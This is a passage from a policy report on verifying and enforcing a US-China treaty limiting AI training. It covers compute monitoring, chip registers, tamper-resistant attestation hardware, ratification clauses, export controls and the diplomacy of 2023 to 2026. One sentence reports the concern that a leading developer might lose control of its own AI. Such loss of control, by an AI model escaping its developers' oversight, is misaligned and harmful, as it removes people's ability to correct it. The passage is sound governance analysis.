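| 10,000 | Just over a day | Probably easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 117 days | Perhaps quite difficult below this size |
| 16 | 2 years | Likely to be challenging |

A secret cluster of 1,000 chips might escape notice and break the limit in under two weeks, but Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit below the level they think dangerous. A run a hundred times larger than the limit would take the same cluster more than three years. A cluster of 10,000 chips could finish it in about 117 days, but foreign intelligence would probably find one that size. Satellites are therefore a reasonable safeguard against very large violations, as long as algorithms don't improve so much that small violations become dangerous too.

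#### Registers of chips

Registers can help inspectors find the smaller clusters. Under the draft, members have 120 days to declare the location, type and number of the chips in every cluster above the threshold, with serial numbers where available. They must update the list at least every 90 days and announce transfers of AI chips two weeks ahead. Inspectors can compare the declarations with manufacturers' sales records, which are useful because few companies make advanced AI chips. A company would have to reveal how much hardware it owns, but not its models or data.

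Smuggled chips are the main weakness. Scher and colleagues think smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China by late 2025. Even the lower figure is enough for a hundred hidden clusters of 1,000 chips. Aarne and Petrie (2025) add, in *Part III* of their study of hardware-based checks, that a government could let some of its registered chips "go missing" and use them in a secret data centre. If some chips really do disappear, other countries would find it hard to prove that a loss was deliberate.

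#### Visits to data centres

A visit can confirm that the declared chips are where they should be and that a suspicious building contains none. Under the 1987 missile treaty, inspectors could monitor the gates of certain former missile factories for thirteen years. They could weigh and sometimes x-ray vehicles leaving the factories without entering them. Inspectors could similarly monitor a data centre from outside by measuring its power use, heat and network traffic.

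These measurements give clues about what the chips are doing. With the methods of 2025, training a model requires chips to exchange data much faster than running a finished one. Members could therefore install slower connections between chips that allow ordinary use but make large training runs impractical. For stronger evidence, inspectors could rerun a sample of the jobs an operator has declared and check whether the results match, but they would need access to code and data that companies want to protect.

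Military and intelligence data centres are even harder to inspect. The draft allows more automated checks and less physical access at sensitive sites. Governments would probably insist on this, but those sites would also be the safest places to hide a secret AI project. Scher and colleagues also worry that some members would see unequal inspections as unfair.

#### Chips that can prove how someone used them

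Aarne and Petrie describe a technology that could ease the conflict between secrecy and assurance. A second processor would sit beside the AI chip in a sealed enclosure, monitor its work, and produce short statements that outsiders could verify, for example that the chip had taken no part in a training run above the limit. The data centre could be cut off from outside networks, with only these statements leaving it. If someone tampered with the enclosure, the device would disable itself.

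Each country would fear that the other had built in a secret weakness. This fear has some basis, since people have long suspected the American National Security Agency of weakening two encryption standards. Aarne and Petrie suggest several answers, including designing the device jointly and fitting it with two monitoring processors, one from each side, so that it locks itself if the processors' results differ. As an example, they say this duplication might raise the added cost from 5% to 10%.

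Inspectors would also have to catch altered devices as they left the factory. Aarne and Petrie propose taking a random sample and testing it thoroughly. If inspectors test a share $p$ of all devices and a cheat has altered $n$ of them, the chance that at least one altered device is in the sample is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If inspectors test one device in 1,000 and a cheat has altered 1,000 devices, the chance of testing at least one altered device is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%. (Aarne and Petrie mislabel this formula as the chance that the sample contains none, but they interpret the result correctly.) The total number of devices in the factory doesn't matter much. The chance would be 95% for a cheat who altered 3,000 devices and less than 10% for one who altered 100.

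These figures assume the test detects every altered device. If it detected only half, the 63% would fall to 39%. With a perfect test, testing three devices in 1,000 would raise the 63% to 95%, but the thorough examination Aarne and Petrie have in mind is expensive.

Sampling therefore works much better against large-scale than small-scale cheating. If each device were as powerful as an H100, 100 altered ones could reach the training ceiling in 117 days, and the factory sample would miss all of them about nine times in ten. Twelve monthly inspections at the same sampling rate would raise the chance of testing at least one of them to about 70%, but by then the training run would have finished. Sampling does almost nothing against theft, because a thief may need only one compromised device to extract a powerful model.

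The statements also cover only data centres that have the special chips. Observers could check that every publicly released model matches a verified training run, but they would know nothing about a model that a government trained on ordinary chips and did not release.

#### What exists and what is still research

Governments could begin monitoring AI with satellites, sales records, mandatory declarations and physical inspections, all of which already exist. The IAEA monitors nuclear sites with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Nobody has yet used these methods together to verify an AI treaty, so it is uncertain whether they would work against a government determined to evade them.

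Methods for telling what a chip is doing are less mature. In 2025, Scher and colleagues described research on AI verification as at an early stage. They expected inspectors to need continuous physical access at first, because the owners of current chips could probably get around remote monitoring. The draft would require owners to switch off chips whose use inspectors could not verify. Checking what an existing model is doing is also much harder than checking that nobody is training a new one. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models weren't obviously capable enough to contribute much to dangerous AI research. If models become able to do more of that research, limiting training alone will achieve less.

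Chips that can prove how they were used are still at the research stage. Some of the components are available, including open-source security processors, but Aarne and Petrie were describing a proposed technology. Scher and colleagues adopted an earlier estimate of two to five years for a version that could resist a capable government with a lot to lose if caught. Counting from late 2025, that version would be ready between late 2027 and late 2030. Less secure versions might take only months. Adding the mechanisms to existing chips might take one or two years, if members already knew where those chips were.

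#### Where inspection affects the decision to join

Exit clauses and voting rules mostly concern a country's control over its own affairs, but inspection terms also affect how far it can rely on other countries to comply. If American companies persuade negotiators to keep inspectors out of their buildings, Chinese companies will get the same protection, and Washington will have to rely on satellites and declarations. A secret Chinese project could then go undetected for longer, which would make the treaty less valuable to the United States. Weaker inspection would also make the treaty less valuable to China if it fears American cheating.

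The same inspection clause probably presents the United States and China with different trade-offs, so it may be worth more to one than to the other. American data centres attract extensive public reporting, so China can learn much about them without a treaty. The United States has more to gain from on-site inspection in China, but its companies also have more secrets to lose if Chinese inspectors visit in return.

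Governments may accept more intrusive checks if they become more frightened. Finke argues that states gave the IAEA unprecedented control because they believed nuclear war was an unacceptable risk. Better technology could also help. A chip that could reliably prove compliance without revealing anything else would give governments more assurance for the same loss of privacy. Funding such chips now could make a treaty easier to join later, even if nobody is ready to negotiate one yet.

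Well-drafted terms could be enough to persuade China to join if it already preferred mutual restraint to a race and hesitated only because it feared foreign inspectors or American cheating. But China would get an exit right, a veto and discreet inspections only after joining, so these terms don't change what it would get by refusing.

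## Changing the choice to stay out: conditional obligations, benefits and penalties

Drafters have three ways to change what China gets by refusing to join. The treaty can delay limits on the United States until China accepts the same limits, it can reserve benefits for members, and its members can penalize China for staying out. All three depend on a difference between what China faces inside the treaty and outside it. A benefit that China would receive anyway gives it no reason to join, and neither does a penalty that would continue after it joined.

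### Limits that wait for named states

A treaty can list the states that must ratify it before it binds anyone. In the worked example, this condition made joining the better choice for China at any level of risk. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 contains such a list, and thirty years later it still hasn't entered into force.

The treaty bans all nuclear explosions, including the underground tests that the 1963 ban allowed. Its negotiators listed 44 states that had nuclear weapons or might be able to build them, and all 44 must ratify before it takes effect. By September 2026 the treaty had 179 ratifications but lacked nine of the 44, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed without ratifying. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and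 Russia revoked its ratification in 2023.

The list has protected the United States and China as intended. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, China never ratified it, and neither country has had to observe a full legal ban that the other could ignore.

The drawback is that each of the 44 states has a veto. India said during the negotiations that it would not sign, and it objected to a list that made the treaty's entry into force depend on it. The talks in the Conference on Disarmament, which works by consensus, ended without agreement in August 1996, and the UN General Assembly adopted the text by a vote instead (IPPNW, *30 years later*, 2026). The treaty therefore could not take effect unless India reversed its refusal. North Korea alone could still block it even if the other eight missing states ratified.

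A treaty that needs ratification by a long list of named states may not take effect even when most of them are willing. If each state independently had a 95% chance of ratifying, two states would both ratify about 90% of the time, but all 44 would do so only about 10% of the time.

One state's refusal to ratify can also encourage another's. According to Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), Russia withdrew its ratification to match the status of the United States, where the first Trump administration had said it would not seek to ratify. Moscow blames Washington for the deadlock, although even if both powers ratified, the treaty would still need ratification by India, Pakistan and North Korea.

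The treaty has achieved something even before entering into force. A preparatory commission in Vienna has brought more than 90% of the planned 337 monitoring facilities into service (Kommersant's *Что такое ДВЗЯИ*). Of the more than 2,000 nuclear test explosions since 1945, fewer than 12 took place in the past three decades. IPPNW, a doctors' movement against nuclear weapons, says all the signatories comply with the ban, but Trump has accused Russia and China of secret tests, which both deny. On-site inspections might settle the matter, but they cannot begin until the treaty enters into force.

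An AI treaty in the same position as the nuclear test ban treaty would probably restrain its signatories less. The established nuclear powers already had working weapons, so they could accept an end to testing. Their restraint may also owe more to voluntary moratoriums, which governments can end at any time, than to the ban. In October 2025 Trump announced that he intended to resume American testing.

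#### A number instead of a list

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, would enter into force 180 days after its 65th ratification, whether or not the great powers had joined. Hungary supplied that ratification in October 1996. Latecomers would have no say in setting up the new inspectorate, and members would eventually stop trading certain chemicals with outsiders. American chemical manufacturers warned that if the United States stayed out, they could lose up to $600 million a year in sales. The Senate approved the convention on 24 April 1997, and both the United States and China ratified it the next day, four days before it entered into force.

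A rule that a treaty takes effect once a set number of countries join can therefore put pressure on a hesitant power, but in AI it would leave the United States exposed. Any 65 countries could bring an AI treaty into force, and if the United States were one of them, it would be bound even if China stayed out.

Negotiators can reduce that risk by weighting the ratifications they count. The Kyoto Protocol needed 55 ratifications to take effect, including industrialised countries responsible for 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. The United States accounted for about 36% of those emissions and Russia for about 17%. Once the United States refused to ratify, the others could not reach 55% without Russia, which did not ratify until late 2004. A few months earlier, the European Union had agreed to support Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization. The threshold gave Russia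 a de facto veto, and it still let the treaty take effect without the largest industrial emitter.

An AI treaty could make its obligations depend on its members holding a set share of the world's computing power, but it would be much simpler to require China's membership by name. If the United States had 70% and China 15%, the United States and the remaining countries could meet an 80% threshold without China. Only a threshold above 85% would make China necessary, and the United States and China would then need at least one other country to reach it. Shares also change as countries build data centres, and measuring them would lead to disputes about smuggled chips.

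#### A core of two, or matching laws

A treaty that needs both the United States and China can start with only those two and let other countries join later. Scher and colleagues describe one such path as a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation. The two governments would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then exchange confidential lists of their most consequential systems each year and notify each other of large training runs. Binding limits would come only after they had tested verification methods together.

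Two parties can ratify a treaty at the same time, so neither has to go first and wait. Reagan and Gorbachev brought the 1987 missile treaty into force by exchanging their instruments of ratification at a meeting in Moscow. The weakness is that the treaty doesn't bind other countries until they join. If the next developer is a couple of years behind, as Scher and colleagues estimate, this is tolerable for a while, but the two parties would have to bring in other countries within that time.

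Instead of starting with a treaty, each country could also pass a law that takes effect only when the other adopts an equivalent one. American law has long allowed this kind of condition. In *Field v. Clark* (1892), the Supreme Court upheld a tariff act that told the president to end duty-free entry for certain goods from countries whose own tariffs he found unfair. A statute usually needs 60 senators to end debate and then simple majorities in both houses, which is a little easier than getting the 67 senators a treaty may need.

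It is hard to decide what counts as equivalent. The European Union promised in 2007 to cut its emissions by 20% by 2020, and by 30% if other countries made comparable efforts. It never moved to 30%. The condition was vague enough that governments could argue about whether others had met it, and because Europe would cut 20% anyway, its refusal to go further didn't worry other countries. An American AI law would need a measurable trigger, such as a Chinese ban on training runs above the American law's FLOP threshold, with access for foreign inspectors. China could still repeal its ban without notice, so the American law would have to lapse if it did.

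#### What the clause might say

A drafter could combine the short list with the preparatory work that has kept the test ban useful:

1. The limits on training begin for all parties 90 days after the United States and China have both ratified and inspectors have confirmed each country's declaration of its AI chips.
2. From the day a state signs, it declares its large data centres and helps the inspectors test their methods. These duties do not wait for the limits.
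3. Any other state may join at any time, and its absence delays nothing.
4. If either the United States or China leaves the treaty or exceeds a limit, the other may suspend its own limits at once, after publishing its evidence.
5. If the limits have not begun within three years, the states that have ratified will meet to decide whether any of them wish to begin without the missing power. No state is bound by that decision unless it agrees.

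The fourth provision addresses a senator's fear that China would join, wait and then leave, although it cannot restore lost time. It also gives each power an excuse to stop complying, since each judges the evidence for itself. The fifth prevents indefinite delay, but it gives Chinese leaders a reason to let the three years run out if they think frightened American officials would vote to begin alone.

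The first provision can also stall after ratification, because China or the United States could argue for years about its own declaration. Drafters could set a deadline for the inspectors' report, but they can't make a country want the limits to take effect.

### Benefits for members

Every member of the United Nations has joined the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The treaty offered members money and trade that outsiders could not get.

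#### Why everyone joined the Montreal Protocol

The trade limits came first, starting in 1990, when members stopped importing the controlled chemicals from non-members. In 1993 they stopped exporting to them as well. They also restricted imports of products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. A non-member that met the treaty's limits and reported its data could get an exemption, so the restrictions penalised non-compliance more than the lack of a signature.

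These trade limits grow stronger as members join. As a toy example, suppose staying out saves a country 10 units but loses it 0.2 units of trade for each member. Joining becomes the better choice once there are more than 50 members. The first members therefore need some other reason to join, but beyond 50, each new member makes it harder for the rest to stay out. Scott Barrett's models of self-enforcing treaties suggest that large ones are unlikely to succeed, but he credits the trade limits with much of the protocol's success.

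Developing countries joined in return for money, and they could also delay their cuts by ten years. In 1990 the members created a fund to pay the extra costs of switching to other chemicals. It began with $160 million for three years, and donors promised up to $80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

The protocol also faced an easier problem than an AI treaty would. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the controls would cost the country about $21 billion over the long run, and that the benefits, mostly from preventing skin cancer deaths, would exceed $1 trillion even if the United States acted alone. Chemical companies were developing substitutes, and a country that kept making the old chemicals gained no strategic power over the others. The largest producers could begin without China, so the fund and the trade limits only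 had to attract the remaining countries, whereas in AI the remaining country is the main rival of the United States.

#### What AI treaty members could offer

Access to AI chips is the closest equivalent to Montreal's trade rules. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, chip sales to members are presumptively approved and sales to outsiders presumptively denied, with both tracked internationally. Members may also keep using their chips for permitted work under supervision, which Scher and colleagues describe as a positive incentive to join.

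Chips are easy to withhold because few companies make the important parts. Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines needed to print them. But chips can strengthen a member that later leaves. The draft is therefore stricter about chipmaking equipment, which can supply a country with chips for many years. Even a sale between members requires an assessment of the risk that the buyer will withdraw, and then the consent of both the United States and China.

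Access to models would be worth less to China, which has strong models and can download open ones from anywhere. It might be worth a good deal to countries without strong models. A member could offer them cheap use of its best permitted models without handing over the weights, though members would have to watch for distillation.

Safety research makes a poor reward for joining the treaty. If an accident in China could harm Americans, Americans gain when Chinese developers learn how to prevent it, whether or not China has signed. Withholding the research would raise the danger that the treaty is meant to reduce. Members could more sensibly reserve for themselves access to joint testing centres and the details of each other's security measures, since those details might help an attacker if they were public.

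Access to members' markets may be the strongest incentive for companies. Members could refuse to buy AI services from developers outside the treaty, much as members of the Montreal Protocol refused products made with banned chemicals. A Chinese company hoping to sell in Europe would then have a reason to press Beijing to join. This works only if the coalition's markets matter more to such companies than their home market. Members would also need to defend the restrictions under trade law, probably by invoking its national security exceptions. China could exclude members' companies in return.

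A fund could help poorer countries register their chips and pay to use computing power they don't own, but it would be unlikely to persuade China to join the treaty. In 1990, the Montreal Protocol's fund set aside an extra $80 million for China and India together, which is less than the cost of 3,000 H100 chips at 2025 prices.

Any benefit for members also has to account for Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips and which China would not accept as an ordinary party. Read literally, the draft's rule for outsiders would create a presumption against selling chipmaking equipment to Taiwan's TSMC. Scher and colleagues propose copying the arrangement for nuclear material, under which Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts international inspections through an agreement with the United States and the IAEA.

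### Penalties and denial

The United States already denies China some of what it needs to compete, without any treaty. This reduces what China can gain by staying out, because it lowers China's chance of catching up. But it can bring China into a treaty only if China expects the denial to ease or end once it joins.

#### American chip controls after November 2026

Washington has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In January 2026 it relaxed its policy for the H200, an older but still powerful Nvidia chip, and similar processors, replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Shipments to China could not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers for domestic use, laboratories in the United States had to test the chips, and a 25% tariff applied when the chips passed through the country (Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments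 to China* (2026)).

Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries, but a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)). Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already provide this much have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which issues the controls, says the rule should stop companies getting around existing restrictions "through remote computing arrangements" in third countries (BIS (2026)).

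The ceiling is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores 15,824, so the ceiling equals about 758 H100s. At the speeds Scher and colleagues assume, that many chips would reach their draft treaty's training limit of $10^{24}$ FLOP in just over two weeks. The American rule therefore hinders very large Chinese projects but allows rentals that could break a strict treaty. The rule counts linked data centres together, but several unconnected ones could each stay below the ceiling.

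The rule is also not a complete ban. Officials will consider licence applications case by case, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), and the rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use. It also formally removes the Biden administration's unenforced AI Diffusion Rule, including a control on exporting model weights. A treaty that relied on these controls would cover the chips but not the finished models.

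Smuggling and relabelling are harder to stop, so the rule adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned customers that meet reporting conditions. The Commerce Department may impose import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The same article reports that Malaysia will require data centres to disclose their chip imports and power use. These disclosures could later help treaty inspectors.

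The controls are a poor way to bring China into a treaty because their terms don't specify any commitment China could make to end them. Beijing can reasonably assume that Washington would keep them even if China accepted limits on training, in which case they would weaken China whether or not it joined. To use them as an incentive, Washington would have to publish a schedule for easing them, for example by allowing more sales of monitored chips after each successful round of inspections. This would be a real concession, because China would keep the chips if it later left the treaty.

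#### Pax Silica

American controls work better if other suppliers apply them too. Pax Silica, a US-led group launched in late 2025, tries to secure the supply of chips, minerals and energy for AI. On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed a declaration that treats protecting these technologies as a shared task. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) lists the partners as Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. They promised stronger safeguards against the theft and illicit transfer of sensitive AI technologies (Business Today's *Nvidia chip row effect*) and plan to set up working groups.

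Taiwan and the Netherlands, two of the most important suppliers, did not sign. The Netherlands had, however, joined Pax Silica in June, as had Germany, Greece and the European Union (Evertiq's *EU ansluter sig till Pax Silica för AI och halvledare* (2026)).

Members expect investment as well as security. The Philippines has proposed a 4,000-acre industrial hub and expects to join by the end of 2026. Local opponents fear environmental damage and the displacement of farming and fishing communities, as *Greta Thunberg joins opposition to Pax Silica ahead of Philippines' signing* (2026) reports.

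The group's first year also shows how a coalition can weaken the incentive to join it. The United States released its new chip rule a day after the declaration. The rule requires licences for Singapore, which had just signed, and for the United Arab Emirates, except in transactions among certain approved companies. Israeli chip designers lose an easier route through the controls unless they already have approval (Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026)). The United States may have good reasons to fear smuggling through friendly countries, but a country deciding whether to join will notice that members did not get reliable access to chips in return.

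A treaty's trade rules could build on Pax Silica's membership and its members' habits of cooperation. At present, Pax Silica sets no limit on anyone's AI, and China could not escape its restrictions by accepting one.

#### Outsiders under the MIRI draft

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, by Scher and colleagues, goes much further than export controls. Members would start with a presumption against selling chips and equipment to outsiders. Outsiders could still rent chips in member countries under monitoring, but the commentary suggests banning both this and access to members' models if necessary. If a country appeared to be building superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and visa bans and appeal to the UN Security Council.

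The draft authorises "Protective Actions" as a last resort, including cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. They may target members, outsiders and countries that have withdrawn. Each action must be necessary and proportionate, and members agree not to retaliate against actions that meet the conditions. Scher and colleagues base these powers on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter.

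A country outside the treaty has not promised to refrain from retaliating, and many lawyers would deny that training a model is an armed attack that justifies force. The threat is particularly hard to believe when made against China, which has nuclear weapons. To carry it out, an American president would have to prefer a possible nuclear war to Chinese progress in AI, and Beijing might doubt that any president would. The threat could also speed up the work it is meant to prevent, or cause it to continue in secret.

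The draft assumes that China and the United States lead the coalition together, so it does not really rely on these measures to bring in China. The penalties are for third countries, against which they are far more credible because those countries would face both powers at once. If China refused, the draft's decision-making structure would be missing half its members.

### Building a lead first and negotiating afterwards

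Some supporters of denial want to postpone the bargain with China until the United States and its allies are stronger. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described such a strategy in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, develop AI quickly and delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use its lead to gain military superiority, and would share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. As the coalition grew, its remaining adversaries would eventually do better to accept the same offer than to keep competing.

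In a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei added that denying chips to autocracies would give democracies a buffer they could use to build AI more carefully. This separate benefit doesn't require China to sign anything. Anthropic also gains commercially when its Chinese competitors lack chips, although that doesn't make the argument wrong.

A larger American lead makes China more willing to sign a treaty but the United States less willing. If denial raised the American chance of winning in the worked example from 0.8 to 0.95, China's value from racing, before allowing for catastrophe, would fall from 0.46 to about 0.27. But the United States would refuse a treaty until the risk of catastrophe passed about 30%, up from 19%. Chinese leaders who understand this may doubt that the United States will ever offer an equal treaty. Amodei's version of the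 strategy does not promise one, since it asks the rival to give up the competition.

Scher and colleagues reject racing ahead for a different reason. They think nobody yet knows how to align very capable systems, so the leader might lose control of its own AI before it could use the lead to negotiate.

In 1979 NATO announced that it would deploy new missiles in Europe unless the Soviet Union agreed to limits on its own missiles. Soviet negotiators walked out when the deployments began in 1983 but returned in 1985, and the United States and the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty in 1987. Gorbachev's rise to power probably mattered as much as the missiles. The threat was useful in bargaining because NATO had said from the start what would stop the deployments.

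The United States had a much larger lead in 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. Under the Baruch Plan, it offered to give them up after an international authority took control of dangerous nuclear work everywhere. The Soviet Union would have had to submit to inspection and abandon its programme while the Americans still had their weapons. It refused, and tested its own bomb three years later. The American lead made catching up urgent for Moscow without giving it any reason to trust that the Americans would disarm.

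#### What the H200 sales reveal

Critics of denial say it hardens China's refusal to cooperate and speeds up its chip industry. The trade in H200s gives some evidence for this. In early November 2026, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Chinese technology companies wanted them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, so headlines about weak Chinese demand are misleading. Several companies had received about 10,000 each. Officials had reportedly told companies they could buy limited quantities for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all, but should prefer Chinese processors for running finished models.

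Beijing's behaviour partly supports the critics. It gave up computing power that its companies needed so that China would not depend on a supplier Washington could cut off. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had argued that excluding American chipmakers would help their Chinese competitors. Nvidia announced on 17 November, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping licensed H200-generation chips to China, after selling $2.4 billion of them in the previous quarter. Chinese officials may take the halt as proof that they were right to be cautious.

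It is less clear that the controls caused this caution. China set up a large state fund for its chip industry in 2014, eight years before the main American restrictions, so it already wanted to make its own chips. It also refused to import chips freely while Washington was permitting sales. Relaxing the controls did not make Beijing want to rely on American chips, and a promise of chips in a treaty might not either. The promise would be worth little to China unless it could survive a change of American president.

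Chinese companies' demand for Nvidia chips supports the case for denying them to China. By the end of October an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times its price a year earlier. Chinese companies have also ordered around 6 million of a weaker Nvidia chip that American rules allow, worth about $70 billion, but expect to receive only about 1% of them in the coming months (The Standard's *Nvidia China clients to get 1pc of ordered RTX chips*). Buyers in a shortage often order more than they need, so the total probably exaggerates demand. Even so, companies wouldn't pay such high prices for H200 servers if domestic chips were good enough, which suggests that the controls still slow China down.

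High prices also make smuggling more profitable, which makes a future treaty harder to verify. AsiaOne reports that small quantities of H200s had entered China through intermediaries and indirect routes. A government that expects to negotiate a treaty based on a register of chips has a reason to prefer open, recorded sales of some chips to a ban it can't enforce.

Denial also hurts the countries that impose it. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule could cut Nvidia's data centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year, although Nvidia expected other customers to take the chips. China's commerce ministry promised unspecified countermeasures (The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026)). China could restrict exports of rare earths, which the United States and its allies depend on it to supply. Trump and Xi still met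 that week as planned, so the rule did not end contact between them, but agreeing to a treaty would be much harder than holding a meeting.

The tools can be combined. A treaty might take effect only when both the United States and China ratify it, allow monitored chip sales to members, and keep restricting sales to everyone else. The table shows when each tool is most likely to influence a state considering staying out.

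| Tool | Where it works best |
|---|---|
| Limits that begin when named states ratify | One or two states are indispensable, and each believes the other will race if it refuses |
| Limits that begin at a numerical threshold | Many states matter, and members can safely start without any particular one |
| A US-China core that others join later | Both powers want limits, and other developers are years behind |
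| National laws triggered by the rival's law | A treaty can't win Senate approval, but both sides can measure whether the laws match |
| Benefits for members | The state values something that members can withhold, and trusts them to keep supplying it |
| Export controls and other penalties | Members control the supply, and the state knows what it must do to have them lifted |
| Building a lead or a coalition first | The rival can't catch up soon, and the leader has committed itself in advance to acceptable terms |

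## What the United States and China have agreed and refused

Since 2023 the United States and China have endorsed some general principles about AI and agreed on ways to discuss it. They have not agreed on any limit on what either may build, or on how to verify one. None of their agreements with each other on AI is legally binding.

The table separates what the two governments put in writing from what American officials have only described aloud. An oral promise can bind a state. In 1933 an international court held Norway to a promise about Greenland that its foreign minister had made in conversation. That minister had written down his words, but nobody has published the words that Trump and Xi used about AI.

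| Date | Item | United States | China | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Joined | Joined | Written, non-binding |
| May 2024 | Geneva talks | Attended | Attended | No agreement |
| November 2024 | Human control of nuclear weapons | Agreed | Agreed | Written, non-binding |
| February 2025 | Paris summit statement | Refused | Signed | Written, non-binding |
| February 2026 | Military AI declaration in Spain | Refused | Refused | Written, non-binding |
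| July 2026 | World AI Cooperation Organization | Outside | Signed | A treaty, binding only on its members once in force |
| September 2026 | AI dialogue and incident channel | Agreed | Agreed | Written, non-binding |
| November 2026 | Humans involved in major military decisions | Agreed, according to Bessent | Not in its readout | Oral only |
| November 2026 | "Joint guardrails" | Announced by Trump | Not in its readout | Oral only |

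### From Bletchley to Paris

At Bletchley Park in England on 1 November 2023, the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union declared that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised to study the risks together and keep meeting, but left each country to set its own policy. The next day a smaller group that included the United States but not China backed government testing of new models. China attended the follow-up summit in Seoul in May 2024 but did not join the ministers' statement.

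American and Chinese officials held their first talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, as Biden and Xi had agreed six months earlier. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI and the Chinese about American restrictions on their technology. They issued no joint statement. At the United Nations that year, however, each government supported the other's non-binding General Assembly resolution on AI. The American resolution was about making AI safe, and the Chinese one was about helping poorer countries to develop it.

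Biden and Xi went further in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. It is the most specific AI commitment that both have put in writing, but it required no change from the United States, where human control had been policy since at least 2022. It also leaves open how far AI may shape the warnings and advice a leader would act on.

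At the Paris summit in February 2025, China joined dozens of countries in signing a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, while the United States and Britain refused. Vice President Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry" and warned other countries against technology partnerships with authoritarian governments. Britain wanted the statement to include more practical detail on governance and pay more attention to national security. Chinese Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing said his country was willing to work with others on AI development and safety.

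The United States refused to sign the Paris statement even though China had accepted the same text, so its objection appears to be about sovereignty. China's signature is weak evidence that it would accept a real limit, because the statement didn't require anyone to slow AI development or admit inspectors.

### The military AI summit in Spain

Both governments endorsed a call for responsible military use of AI at a summit in The Hague in February 2023. At the next summit, in Seoul in September 2024, the United States endorsed a "blueprint for action" and China did not. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026, both declined to sign the declaration. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed it, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

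China's delegate, the arms control official Li Chijiang, told the summit that weapon systems must stay under human control and that countries should give up their "obsession with absolute military advantage". He also said China would continue bringing AI into its armed forces but would not enter an arms race. In its summary of his remarks, the Chinese foreign ministry did not explain why China refused to sign.

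Geopolitechs summarises an explanation for both refusals by Jin Liang, a reporter for the state newspaper Beijing Daily. He thinks China found the principles vague and saw nothing in them to offset the advantage of countries that had started earlier. He also thinks China was catching up quickly and wanted room to continue. In his view, the United States feared losing its lead and its freedom to deploy new systems, and preferred to write rules with its allies. This is one journalist's interpretation, and a Chinese state newspaper has little reason to describe American motives favourably.

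Jin adds that both countries worried that rivals would break the rules undetected, which he calls a prisoner's dilemma. That would be a good reason to refuse a binding treaty without inspections, but it is less convincing for a non-binding declaration, which either country could have signed while still developing whatever it liked. They may have feared that others would come to expect them to follow the declaration, or they may have seen no benefit in signing. The Trump administration's general dislike of international AI rules would also explain the American refusal.

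### Beijing in May and Washington in September

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. At the first meeting, in Beijing, they agreed to start a formal dialogue on AI. The South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* describes a shared worry that terrorists and criminal gangs would misuse the technology.

Specialists thought the meeting achieved little else for technology policy. Junmin Wang, a sociologist who contributed to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, called it "almost unfruitful" on science and technology. In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, Liu (2026) compared the two governments' accounts, in which Washington promoted deals and Beijing a doctrine, and found that they used "strategic stability" to mean different things.

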